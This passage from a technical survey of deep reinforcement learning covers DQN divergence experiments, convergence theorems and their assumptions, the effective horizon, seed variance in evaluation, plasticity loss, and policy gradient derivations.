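| Q-learning | Current | Current | 61% |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Target | Current | 33% |
| Target Q-learning | Target | Target | Low, similar to double Q-learning |
| Double Q-learning | Current | Target | About 10% |

Correcting for overestimation alone therefore cut the failure rate from 61% to 33%. Taking the values from a separate network reduced it further.

### More than 57,000 runs on Atari

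These percentages come from an experiment in which van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants of DQN in 336 settings on 57 Atari games, with three replications each, for a total of 57,456 runs. Besides the four targets, they varied the number of real rewards that the agent adds up before bootstrapping (1, 3 or 10), the size of the network, and how strongly replay prioritises steps with large errors. Stronger prioritisation makes learning more off-policy because it changes how often the agent updates each state.

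The rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in magnitude. Van Hasselt and colleagues use the term "soft divergence" for estimates that pass this limit but don't grow forever.

None of the runs diverged without bound, but soft divergence was common. Estimates often rose above a million and then usually fell back below 100, much as in the two-state example with the extra number.

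| Change in the set-up | Soft divergence, plain Q-learning | Soft divergence, double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 10 real rewards before bootstrapping | 94% → 21% | Also falls |
| From small to larger networks | 53% → 67% | About 10% throughout |
| From uniform replay to strong prioritisation | 52% → 77% | 2% → 23% |

Longer returns made learning more stable and prioritisation made it less stable, as the theory of the deadly triad predicts. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to be more stable because they would behave more like tables, but with plain Q-learning they were less stable.

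The threshold of 100 is generous. Real values in these games are usually much smaller, so an estimate of 90 counts as stable even if the true value is 5. The runs were also short, at about 20 million frames each.

Runs with soft divergence tended to score worse, but some Q-learning agents with value estimates of around 1,000 still played reasonably well because their estimates ranked the actions roughly correctly. The setting with the best median score even used plain Q-learning, with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay.

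### What each remedy guarantees

A target network slows divergence in the two-state example but does not prevent it. While the target network's copy of the weight is frozen at w′, updates in the first state pull w towards 1.8w′. The next copy is taken from the updated weight, so the weight grows by up to 80% per copy instead of 8% per update. Proofs for target networks need more than the target network itself. *Q-Learning with Stable Infinite-Dimensional Linear Function Approximation* (Wang, 2026) cites a guarantee for linear features that combines a target network with truncation, which caps values at a fixed limit. It also cites an analysis showing that standard linear Q-learning can remain bounded without converging to a solution of the Bellman equation.

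In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) proved a convergence result for neural networks that needs neither a target network nor a replay memory. The result relies on layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales a layer's outputs so that their mean is 0 and their length as a vector is at most 1, whatever the input.

Their proof starts from a condition under which the average update always moves the weights closer to a solution. For linear values with a single weight, the condition is that

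γ × (gradient at the next state) × (gradient at the current state) − (gradient at the current state)²

must be negative on average over the data. In the two-state example, the gradients are 1 and 2, so an update in the first state gives 2γ − 1, the same factor that made the weight grow.

The condition can fail when gradients are much larger at the next states than at the states in the data, which can happen with off-policy data. Layer normalisation limits the size of the features in every state, so the mismatch can't become arbitrarily large. A small ℓ2 penalty on the last layer's weights cancels the remaining mismatch. Nonlinear networks add another source of instability, which shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, where k is the width of the layer. If the layer is wide enough, learning converges even with off-policy data.

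The theorem gives no minimum width for the network. It also assumes that the weights stay in a bounded region, that the step sizes shrink in the usual way, and that the data come from a fixed distribution, whereas a real agent's data shift as its policy changes. Gallici and colleagues point out that learning can converge to a solution that differs from the true Q-function, and that a strong penalty pulls the weights towards zero.

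In experiments, combining layer normalisation with the penalty stabilised learning on Baird's counterexample. Most of the improvement came from layer normalisation, and the penalty made little difference on its own. In all the other environments tested, layer normalisation alone was enough.

Gallici and colleagues built an agent on this basis called PQN, which collects fresh data from many copies of a game at once instead of replaying old data. PQN reached human level on 40 of the 57 Atari games and fell short mainly on those that are hard to explore. It trained on all 57 games in about the time a traditional DQN needs for one. Adding a replay memory of a million steps made training take about six times as long without changing the final performance.

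Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs using averages over many inputs, has a less consistent record. In *On BatchNorm Forward Modes in Value-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Palenicek, Henaff and colleagues (2026) added it to C51, a distributional version of DQN. Performance over the course of training was 48% of the unnormalised agent's when the target was computed with averages stored from earlier batches, and 154% when only that setting was changed, to use averages from the current batch. Gallici and colleagues, who had also seen batch normalisation fail, leave its theory as an open question.

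Another remedy changes the loss function. The network assigns probabilities to a row of bins covering the possible values, instead of predicting one number, and the mean of this distribution is the value estimate. The target is a bell curve spread over neighbouring bins, and the cross-entropy loss measures how far the prediction is from it. In Palenicek and colleagues' tests on 26 Atari games, this loss, called HL-Gauss, raised PQN's final aggregate score to about 4.67 with either normalisation method, up from 4.14 with layer normalisation and 4.59 with batch normalisation.

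Binning also bounds the estimates, because a mean can't lie outside the outermost bins. With suitable bins, soft divergence becomes impossible, though the estimates can still be wrong within those bounds.

### Do larger networks still make it worse?

Larger networks usually perform better in supervised learning. They also scored higher in the 2018 study, although their value estimates overshot more often. The networks in that study had at most a few million weights, and recent experiments with larger value networks have been less encouraging, unless researchers also changed the architecture or the training.

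In *TQL*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) trained transformers, the architecture behind language models, to estimate Q-values from fixed data sets. When they enlarged a plain transformer from 0.4 million to 26 million parameters, average success on a group of five tasks fell from 46% to 6%. Across all 25 tasks, the performance of earlier methods fell 10.6% on average between the smallest and largest sizes.

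The larger transformers had come to rely on only a few inputs, and their value estimates had become jagged. Dong and colleagues added a term to the loss that keeps the network's attention spread over more inputs. With this term, the largest transformer performed 43% better than the smallest.

In *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) tested which part of an agent fails to scale. Their agent has an encoder that learns to predict rewards and next states, a critic that learns Q-values by bootstrapping, and an actor that chooses actions. On two difficult simulated running tasks, the encoder scaled well with ordinary training once it had a modern architecture. Most enlarged critics got much worse under ordinary training, and those without residual connections (shortcuts around layers) collapsed.

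The critic scaled best when Ma and colleagues combined a good architecture with dynamic sparse training, which keeps 60% of the connections switched off and regularly changes which ones are off. They reached 362 million parameters by training each part in the way that suited it. They attribute much of the critic's trouble with scaling to plasticity loss, a network's declining ability to learn from new data. The contrast with the encoder suggests that size causes problems mainly when combined with bootstrapping.

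The 2018 finding that larger value networks are less stable therefore still holds for plain designs. Larger networks also scored higher in 2018, but newer studies show that this doesn't happen automatically, though the right changes can restore the gain. The comparison is indirect because the newer studies mainly measure agents' performance and do not count impossible value estimates.

### What the convergence theorems assume

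Convergence alone does not guarantee a good policy. A separate group of theorems limits how far the learned policy can fall short of the optimal one. They typically rely on some combination of four assumptions:

- Realisability means that the class of functions the network can represent contains the true optimal Q-function.
- Completeness means that if we apply a Bellman update to any function in the class, the result is also in the class.
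- Coverage means that no relevant policy visits any part of the task far more often than the data do. If a policy spends 10% of its time in a state that makes up 0.1% of the data, the ratio is 100, and the error bound grows with the largest such ratio.
- Mixing means that steps far apart in time are almost independent.

If the learner samples both states, the two-state example satisfies realisability and coverage but not completeness. A Bellman update turns the estimates w and 2w into 1.8w and 1.8w, which no weight can represent. The fitting step must replace these values with ones that a weight can represent, and this increases the error.

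Realisability is at least plausible for large networks. *Deep neural networks can provably solve Bellman equations for Markov decision processes* (Jentzen, Kleinberg and Kruse, 2025) proves that networks can approximate Q-functions using a number of parameters that grows only polynomially with the state dimension. The proof assumes that networks can also approximate the rewards and transitions efficiently. It shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

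Completeness is harder to justify. *An Incomplete Theory for RL*, a blog post about open problems, calls it "a strange assumption" because adding a single function to a complete class can make the class incomplete. Engineers would not expect an algorithm to break because its network became slightly more flexible.

Halgryn, Meylahn and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Independence Assumption*, use completeness, coverage and mixing to bound the error of an idealised DQN. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the average shortfall of the learned policy is at most

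C φ √|A| / (1 − γ)² × n^(−s/(2s + 2d)) + 4 γ^(K+1) R_max / (1 − γ)²

Here n is the number of samples in each round of fitting, K is the number of rounds, |A| is the number of actions, and R_max is the largest reward. The constant φ measures coverage, s is the smoothness of the Bellman targets, and d is their effective dimension. The second term becomes negligible after enough rounds, so the first term determines how much data the agent needs.

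Earlier work assumed independent samples, which gives an exponent of −s/(2s + d). With s = 1 and d = 10, halving the first term takes 2^12 (4,096) times as much data if the samples are independent, and 2^22 (about 4 million) times as much if they are dependent.

At γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. If C and φ are both 1 and there are four actions, the first term of the bound stays above 200 until n reaches 10^44. With rewards between −1 and 1, no policy can fall short by more than 200, so the bound gives an assessor no usable information for any smaller n.

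The theorem also describes a somewhat different algorithm from the one people run. It assumes that the data come from one fixed policy and that each round finds the best-fitting network. It also requires the samples in a minibatch to stay in their original order without duplicates, whereas the standard sampler draws them at random and may repeat them. Halgryn and colleagues checked the dependence between samples in three simple environments. Replay reduced the dependence, and what remained decayed roughly exponentially, as their theory requires.

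Other recent results have similar limits. In *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning*, Kolomeytsev (2026) studies agents that learn state values and use a model to choose actions, and splits their shortfall into six kinds of error. The proof that the shortfall disappears covers only an idealised procedure with fresh samples and exact scores for every action. For the practical version with replay, Kolomeytsev gives conditions the six errors would have to meet. In *Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces*, Qi (2026) analyses the smoothness of Bellman targets in a class of random processes with known dynamics, and explicitly does not claim that Q-learning converges as used in practice.

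Wang instead restores contraction by restricting the approximator. Roughly, each estimate must be a weighted average of stored numbers, so the fitting step can't enlarge an error. This rules out the two-state example, where the second estimate is always double the weight. With this restriction, Wang bounds the largest error in any state. The statistical part of the bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, but an error remains if the approximator can't represent the true values. For neural networks, the method trains only the output layer and keeps the other, pretrained weights fixed.

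An assessor can check some of these assumptions for a real agent, but not the most important ones.

| Assumption | What an assessor can check |
|---|---|
| Realisability | Very little, because the true Q-function is unknown |
| Completeness | How well the network fits its targets; a good fit covers only the functions that came up in training |
| Coverage | Whether known situations are missing from the data; the full ratio depends on where every relevant policy would go |
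| Mixing | Estimates from recorded data, as in Halgryn and colleagues' tests |
| Fixed data distribution | Usually false for an agent that learns from its own changing behaviour |
| Sufficient width | Nothing definite, because Gallici and colleagues prove that a width exists without giving it |
| Bounded weights and shrinking step sizes | The training code |

A better algorithm can't always make up for a lack of completeness. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* cites two papers, from 2021 and 2024, that prove realisability and coverage are not enough for learning from a fixed data set. In the first, Dylan Foster and colleagues construct tasks where any algorithm needs more data as the number of states grows. Function approximation is used instead of a table to avoid that growth, so it loses its advantage in these tasks.

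The blog post calls the question open for agents that collect their own data, and the researchers who stated it formally conjecture that the answer is again negative. They also proved a positive result for agents that can return to any state they have already seen and try again from there. This is possible in many simulators but rarely in the physical world.

### Why a value estimate is not a bound on risk

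If a designer uses a value network to measure danger, discounting makes it understate the risk of later crashes, even when its values are exact. Suppose a crash gives a reward of −1 and ends the run, and everything else gives 0. The value of a state is then minus the probability of a crash, with later crashes discounted. At γ = 0.99, a crash that is certain to happen in 100 steps gives a value of only about −0.37.

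Value iteration on a table has an error bound that holds in every state, but deep Q-learning has no comparable bound. Layer normalisation can make the value estimates converge, but possibly to the wrong values. The performance guarantees proved so far apply only to an average over states, so an average error of 0.01 still allows an error of 1 in one state out of a hundred.

Dangerous states are often rare in the data, so value estimates tend to be least reliable where they matter most. Choosing the action with the highest estimate makes this worse, because it favours actions whose danger the network underestimates. Some methods for fixed data sets lower the values of unfamiliar actions, as Dong and colleagues note. This makes the agent more cautious, but the estimates are still not guaranteed limits.

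An impossible value, such as −3 in the crash example, proves that something is wrong, but an estimate can also be wrong when its value is plausible. To measure the risk, an assessor has to run the agent and count the crashes. If 300 independent runs produce none, the crash rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, as long as the agent and the conditions stay the same as in the test.

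## How much experience learning needs, and how reliably it succeeds

An agent can learn the value of an action only if its experience includes what follows from that action. For tabular methods, classical theory gives bounds on how long an agent must explore to gather enough experience.

### Systematic and random exploration

In a corridor of ten rooms with three doors each, one door in every room leads on and the other two end the run. Only the last correct door gives a reward. An agent that picks doors at random reaches the reward once in 3^10 = 59,049 runs on average, so it needs about 41,000 runs for a 50% chance of reaching it at least once.

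R-MAX, an algorithm that Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2002, explores systematically. It assumes that every action it has not yet tried gives the largest possible reward from then on. It plans the best route under this assumption, follows that route, and replaces the assumption with what it observes. If the task is deterministic, each run either follows an optimal policy or tries at least one new action in some state. With S states and A actions, there are S × A state-action pairs to try, so S × A runs of T steps are enough, or SAT steps in total. For the corridor, that is at most 30 runs, or 300 steps.

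Optimism does not help in a task without structure. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state and only one sequence gives a reward, an agent can do little better than try every sequence. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove that T⌈A^T/2⌉ steps of experience give an even chance of finding the optimal policy in any deterministic task with A actions and episodes of T steps. They also prove that some tasks need almost that many. With three actions, this is 295,250 steps for ten-step episodes and about 35 billion for 20-step episodes.

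Random transitions increase the experience needed, because the agent has to try each action many times. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) surveys bounds for this case. For tabular methods, the fewest runs needed to get within ε of the optimal return grows as SAT³/ε², where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps per run. With 100 states, three actions, ten steps, rewards of at most 1 per step and ε = 1, that is 300,000 runs, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

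These bounds don't cover ordinary deep agents. An Atari game has far too many states for SAT to give a useful bound, and the agents don't explore optimistically. DQN occasionally takes a random action, and PPO, a policy-gradient method, samples its actions from a probability distribution. R-MAX also needs an exact record of which actions it has tried in which states, which a network doesn't provide as a table does. Theorists have extended optimistic exploration to linear features, where the bounds depend on the number of features instead of the number of states. But Steier warns that applying these bounds to the features of an arbitrary deep network can give false confidence.

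For random exploration that leaves only the exponential worst case, which suggests that deep reinforcement learning should hardly ever work.

### BRIDGE: 155 tasks with exact tables

To find out why deep reinforcement learning often works, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a collection of 155 deterministic benchmark tasks small enough to tabulate, with at most 100 million states each. The collection has 67 tasks from Atari games, 55 levels of Procgen (a set of procedurally generated games) and 33 MiniGrid grid worlds. A program tried every action in every state and stored the reward and the next state. The researchers used these tables to find the exact optimum for each task. They then trained PPO and DQN on the same tasks for 5 million steps. PPO found an optimal policy in 95 tasks and DQN in 117.

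The random policy picks every action with equal probability. Its Q-function gives the average return from taking an action once and then acting at random until the end. The tables show that in 104 of the 155 tasks, always taking the action with the highest of these Q-values is optimal. This is one round of policy iteration starting from the random policy.

| Greedy on the random policy's Q-function | PPO finds an optimal policy | PPO does not | Total |
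|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 80 | 24 | 104 |
| Not optimal | 15 | 36 | 51 |
| Total | 95 | 60 | 155 |

PPO therefore succeeded in 77% of the tasks with this property and in 29% of those without it.

Part of the regularity is mathematically guaranteed. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the property holds in every deterministic task whose only reward is for reaching a goal, which includes all 33 MiniGrid tasks. It holds in 71 (58%) of the other 122 tasks.

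The corridor is also a goal task, so it has the property even though random exploration almost never succeeds there. In the first room, the correct door has a Q-value of 1/3^9, or 1 in 19,683, and the others have 0. These values rank the doors correctly, but an agent needs a great many random runs to detect the difference. A useful measure of difficulty has to account for the number of runs needed.

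### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues derive their measure from a simple algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy), which chooses its actions one at a time. For the next step, it tries every sequence of k actions, follows each with random play to the end of the run, and repeats this m times. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the best average and moves on. Over T steps this takes T²A^k m steps of experience. Writing m as a power of A turns the expression into T²A^H, with

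H = k + log_A m

The effective horizon is the smallest H at which GORP finds an optimal policy at least half the time. Each additional unit of H multiplies the experience needed by the number of available actions.

In the corridor, H is close to the full length of ten. If every correct door gave a reward immediately, H would be 1, because a single random run per door would identify the right one. H would still be 1 if the agent received the total only at the end of the run. A task is therefore hard for random exploration when random play rarely reaches the rewards, not simply when the rewards are delayed.

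For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, H is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 184 million steps. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million, less than a hundredth of that bound. The worst-case bound for the same task is about 10^25 steps.

The next table shows how well several bounds predict PPO's results. The error factor is the typical ratio between the predicted and actual number of steps, and the last column gives the share of tasks where the bound correctly predicts whether PPO succeeds.

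| Predictor | Rank correlation | Median error factor | Success predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 72 billion | 63% |
| SAT | 0.26 | 20 | 67% |
| Random runs needed to try everything | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 72% |
| Lookahead that ignores later rewards | 0.69 | 110,000 | 75% |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 86% |
| DQN's actual number of steps | 0.77 | 2.3 | 85% |

The effective horizon ranks tasks for PPO about as well as another deep agent's results do. The accuracy in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because always predicting success would be right 61% of the time for PPO. For DQN, the forecasts are right 86% of the time, against 75% for always predicting success. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose the cut-off between success and failure after seeing the results, so a forecast made in advance would probably be less accurate.

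Calculating the measure also requires the full table, which nobody has for a task of realistic size. To keep the tables manageable, the researchers cut all tasks to between 10 and 200 steps. For most Atari games they allowed two actions per second, so a ten-step task covers five seconds of play. In a deterministic task, a fixed sequence of actions is enough, so GORP never has to generalise from one state to another.

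In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) extended earlier work on deterministic tasks to stochastic ones. They made the BRIDGE tasks stochastic by adding sticky actions, which give the previous action a 25% chance of being repeated at each step. In more than half of these tasks, acting greedily on the random policy's Q-function still earned at least 95% of the optimal return. Their new algorithm, SQIRL, fits a neural network to the returns of random play and then applies at most four Bellman updates, which limits how much value errors can compound.

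SQIRL solved 69 of the 155 tasks, compared with 96 for PPO, 76 for DQN and 26 for GORP. It solved 85% of the tasks that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed. This supports the idea that SQIRL, PPO and DQN depend on the same property, although Laidlaw and colleagues tuned SQIRL separately for each task. On six full-length Atari games, SQIRL beat both PPO and DQN in three and lost to both in two.

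An agent's failure to learn a behaviour does not show that its network is incapable of it. The effective horizon depends on the reward and on the policy the agent starts from. If a developer adds rewards for intermediate steps or starts from a pre-trained policy, the agent may learn a behaviour that random exploration would never have found.

### Hard-exploration games

Montezuma's Revenge, in which DQN scored nothing, is the best-known game of this kind. Laidlaw and colleagues included it in BRIDGE but limited play to 15 steps, or six seconds, because ten steps were too few to reach any reward and 20 produced too many states.

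Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2021, avoids the exponential growth in search by saving its progress. It keeps an archive of the places it has reached, restores the emulator to one of them and explores at random from there. In the corridor, saving after the fifth room replaces one search through 59,049 sequences with two searches through 243 each. Go-Explore scored far above the human benchmark on Montezuma's Revenge. Because a robot can't restore an earlier state of the world, another version trains a policy to return to the saved places.

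### One algorithm, many different agents

Two training runs of tabular Q-learning with different random numbers converge to the same values, but deep agents are not guaranteed to do so. Whether their training succeeds can depend on the random seed, a number that sets the initial weights, the exploratory actions and the order of the training data.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained ten agents to run in the HalfCheetah simulator. All ten used the same policy-gradient algorithm, TRPO, with identical settings except for the random seed. When the ten were split into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves looked like those of two different algorithms (p = 0.0016). The paper reports one of 126 possible splits, so the result shows that averages over five seeds can be misleading, but not how often this happens.

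Scores also depended on the implementation and the size of the network. With the same network, three implementations of TRPO averaged 1,939, 834 and 205 on HalfCheetah. On another task, an implementation of PPO scored 2,790 with a small network and 61 with a larger one.

Researchers' reporting habits hid much of this variation. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out that all the papers Henderson and colleagues reviewed used five seeds or fewer, and that some averaged only the best training runs. If a method works half the time, the best of five runs will succeed 31 times out of 32.

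Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, tested how the number of training runs affects reported scores on Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games with 100,000 steps of experience per game. They trained each of five algorithms 100 times and drew smaller samples from the results. Published comparisons usually used three to ten training runs, but a stable median score required 50 to 100. Few laboratories have the computing power for that many, since even five runs on the full set of Atari games take more than 1,000 days on a single graphics processor.

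Some rankings also depended on how researchers reported the scores. The algorithm CURL appeared to beat the older DER because CURL's developers had reported its highest score during training, while DER's developers had reported its score at the end. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way as CURL, DER came out well ahead.

Reporting a confidence interval is an improvement, but a small sample can make the interval wrong. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares several ways of calculating an interval for the average return from ten DQN training runs on a simple navigation task. Four of them produced intervals that missed the true mean. A method that makes fewer assumptions produced one that included it, but such intervals can be too wide to be useful.

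To get more reliable comparisons from few training runs, Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It works well for ranking algorithms but is the wrong statistic for safety because it leaves out the worst results. They also suggest plotting the share of training runs that score above each threshold, which shows the failures.

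Running more seeds does not help if the ranking of methods changes with the amount of training data. Korkmaz (2026), in *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, compared standard methods at 100,000 interactions and at 200 million frames. At 200 million frames, methods that learn a whole distribution of returns did best. At 100,000 interactions, the older dueling network (the source of Rainbow's separate estimates of state values and advantages) had a median score of 23% of human level, compared with 9% for the distributional method C51.

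Many studies of learning from little data had assumed that the best method at 200 million frames was also the strongest baseline at 100,000 interactions. DrQ's reported gain was 82% over a version of Rainbow adapted to small amounts of data, but 11% when Korkmaz compared DrQ directly with the dueling network it builds on. The dueling network does not lead on every measure, since its mean score of 29% is slightly below C51's 31%. Korkmaz also ran every method with DrQ's settings, which may suit the dueling network better than the others.

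Korkmaz also proves that such reversals can occur with linear features. A small set of features needs less data to fit than a large one but leaves a larger permanent error, so it can perform better at first and worse as data accumulates. An assessor who finds one training method safer than another in short experiments therefore can't assume it will still be safer in longer ones.

### Networks that stop learning

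A network with plasticity loss responds less and less to new data, whereas a table entry with a constant step size moves the same fraction of the distance to its target on its millionth update as on its first.

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed that training too heavily on early experience can do lasting damage to an agent's learning. They let an agent collect 100 data points on a simulated four-legged running task, updated its networks 100,000 times on those points, then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new steps. No practitioner would train this way, but a milder version of the problem appeared with only nine updates per step.

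That agent performed poorly because its networks were overtrained. The data it had collected were good enough, since a freshly initialised agent learned quickly when Nikishin and colleagues gave it the same data.

To remedy this, they periodically reset some or all of the network's layers while keeping the replay memory. The score drops after each reset and usually recovers within a few thousand steps. On a set of simulated control tasks, resets raised the SAC agent's interquartile mean score from 501 to 656. On Atari 100k, they raised another agent's score from 38% to 48% of human level.

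One symptom of lost plasticity is dormant neurons, units whose output stays close to zero whatever the network's input. Many networks use units that output zero and pass back no gradient when their own input is negative. If a unit's input is negative for all the data, its weights stop changing.

Castanyer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found more dormant neurons in deeper networks. To test the effect of changing targets, they trained image classifiers and reshuffled the labels from time to time. Deep networks learned fixed labels easily but failed to recover after reshuffles, while shallow ones partly recovered. A reinforcement learner faces such changes constantly, because its policy alters the data and its estimates alter the targets.

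The problem also occurs outside reinforcement learning. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that deep networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually came to learn no better than shallow ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that this takes a few million gradient steps. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps reinitialising a small number of little-used units during training.

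*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts about fifty remedies and recommends starting with general ones such as layer normalisation, which often do as well as specialised methods. Castanyer and colleagues added shortcuts between layers and used an optimiser that accounts for the curvature of the loss. Together, these changes improved the performance of PQN, the agent that trains without replay, in 90% of the Atari games, though with only three seeds per game.

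It is still hard to tell in advance which remedy a task needs. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, trained SAC on three control tasks with added noise. Resets helped on the two harder tasks, and overall their advantage grew as the agent's observations became noisier. Adding layer normalisation to the resets made results worse with noisy observations but better with noisy actions. In the hardest settings, the main cause of failure was diverging value estimates, not a gradual loss of plasticity. For PPO, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, found that the amount of exploration noise significantly affects how much plasticity the network loses.

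### What a test of one agent covers

A trained agent is one sample from the distribution of agents its training procedure could have produced. If the developer freezes the agent's weights and deploys it, the assessor can test it directly. *Let's Play Again* (2019) finds that even a single trained Atari agent needs repeated evaluation, because its scores vary from one playthrough to the next.

Testing one agent gives little evidence about the next one trained by the same procedure. To be 95% confident that fewer than one training run in ten produces an agent with a certain fault, an assessor needs 29 separately trained agents, all without the fault, even if the test never misses it. If only five agents are tested, a typical number in research, and none has the fault, the fault rate could still be as high as 45% at the same confidence level.

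Further training also makes earlier test results unreliable. MEME's score on Beam Rider fell as training went on, and an agent with resets performs poorly for a while after each one. If an assessor finds a fault late in training, the developer may not be able to correct it with new data, because the network may have lost too much plasticity. The developer can retrain from scratch, but results vary between runs, so the new agent may have faults that the old one did not.

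## Policy gradients: from guaranteed improvement to robots and language models

An agent that learns Q-values estimates what each action is worth and takes the best one. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. A neural network receives the state and outputs a probability for each action, and training moves the weights in the direction that raises the expected return. These methods suit robots because the network can output the mean and spread of a motor command, whereas Q-learning would have to find the maximum over infinitely many commands. They also suit language models, which already output a probability for each possible next piece of text.

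### Why exact policy iteration never gets worse

The advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better it is to take that action once than to follow the current policy. Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, start from an identity that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002:

new return = old return + Σ ρ_new(s) Σ π_new(a | s) A_old(s, a)

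Here ρ_new(s) is the expected number of visits to state s under the new policy, with later visits discounted. In every state, exact policy iteration picks an action whose advantage is at least zero. No term in the sum is then negative, so the new policy is at least as good as the old one, however often it visits each state.

With a neural network, estimation errors make the expected advantage negative in some states. Whether the update helps then depends on how often the new policy visits those states, but the agent's data come from the old policy.

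### Deriving the policy gradient

The expected return J(θ) is the sum, over all possible runs, of each run's probability times its total reward. Changing the weights θ changes only the probabilities. Since the gradient of a probability P equals P × ∇log P, the gradient of J is the average of ∇log P(run) × reward(run). The agent can estimate this average by running its policy.

The probability of a run is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the transition terms drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on the policy's parameters θ. Therefore the agent needs no model of the environment, and the reward can come from any source, including a program that outputs only 0 or 1.

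An action can't affect rewards that the agent has already received, so the total reward can be replaced by Q(s, a). We can also subtract V(s), because the average of ∇log π over a policy's own actions is zero. The result is the policy gradient theorem, here in the form given by Cen and Chi (2023), in *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control*:

∇J(θ) = 1/(1 − γ) × average of ∇log π(a | s) A(s, a)

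The average is over the policy's actions and the states it visits, again with later visits discounted. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a detailed proof for continuous states and actions. Many implementations leave out this discount. *Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (Voelcker, Brunnbauer and colleagues, 2025) calls the omission a common approximation that "could be considered an error".

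Subtracting V(s) leaves the average update unchanged but can remove a lot of noise. Suppose an agent chooses with equal probability between two actions, one with a reward of 10 and the other with a reward of 12. For the weight that favours the better action, ∇log π is +0.5 when the agent takes that action and −0.5 when it takes the other. Multiplying by the raw rewards gives updates of +6 and −5, which average 0.5. If we first subtract V(s), which is the average reward of 11, both updates are 0.5.

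### Actor and critic

Since V is unknown, most methods train a second network to estimate it. The policy network is called the actor and the value network is called the critic. After each step, the error δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) estimates the advantage. If the step went better than the critic predicted, the update makes the actor more likely to choose that action.

This estimate bootstraps, so the critic's errors carry over into it, whereas full returns are noisier. Generalised advantage estimation mixes the two by summing the temporal-difference errors from the current step onward, with weight (γλ)^k on the error k steps ahead. At λ = 0 it uses only the current step's error, and at λ = 1 it uses all the recorded rewards.

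The critic learns on-policy, from data the current actor has just generated, which removes one part of the deadly triad. However, the agent must discard its data after a few updates. Other actor-critic methods, such as SAC, train a critic for Q(s, a) and move the actor's output in the direction that increases Q. Voelcker and colleagues show on a simple example that this produces much steadier updates, provided the critic is accurate. Such methods usually need a replay memory, which makes them off-policy. Their agent, REPPO, trains an accurate enough critic on fresh data alone, and the same settings worked on more than 30 simulated control tasks.

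### What is proved for tables

Gradient ascent might stop at a poor policy, because a policy-gradient update is not a contraction and the return can depend on the weights in a complicated way. Cen and Chi survey convergence results for tabular softmax policies, which store one number per state-action pair and turn these numbers into probabilities. With exact gradients and a constant step size of at most (1 − γ)³/8, these policies converge to an optimal one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) shows that the gap between the policy's return and the optimal return shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t updates, if training can start in any state.

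The constant in that rate can be enormous. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, construct tasks where the number of updates needed to converge grows at least as fast as the number of states raised to the power 2^(c/(1 − γ)), for some constant c. The bound holds even with exact gradients and a reasonable starting policy. The gradient for each action is proportional to the probability of taking it, so if the best action's probability falls close to zero, it rises again extremely slowly.

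The natural policy gradient avoids this dependence on the number of states. It rescales the gradient according to how strongly each weight affects the action probabilities. In a table with rewards between 0 and 1, its shortfall after T updates is at most

( log |A| / η + 1/(1 − γ)² ) / T

where |A| is the number of actions and η is the step size. At γ = 0.99, even with a very large step size, it takes 10,000 updates to bring this bound down to 1, on a scale where returns can reach 100. Adding a small reward for randomness, called an entropy bonus, makes convergence faster still. But the agent then converges to a slightly different policy, which can fall short of the optimum by up to τ log |A|/(1 − γ), where τ is the size of the bonus. With four actions and τ = 0.01, that is about 1.4.

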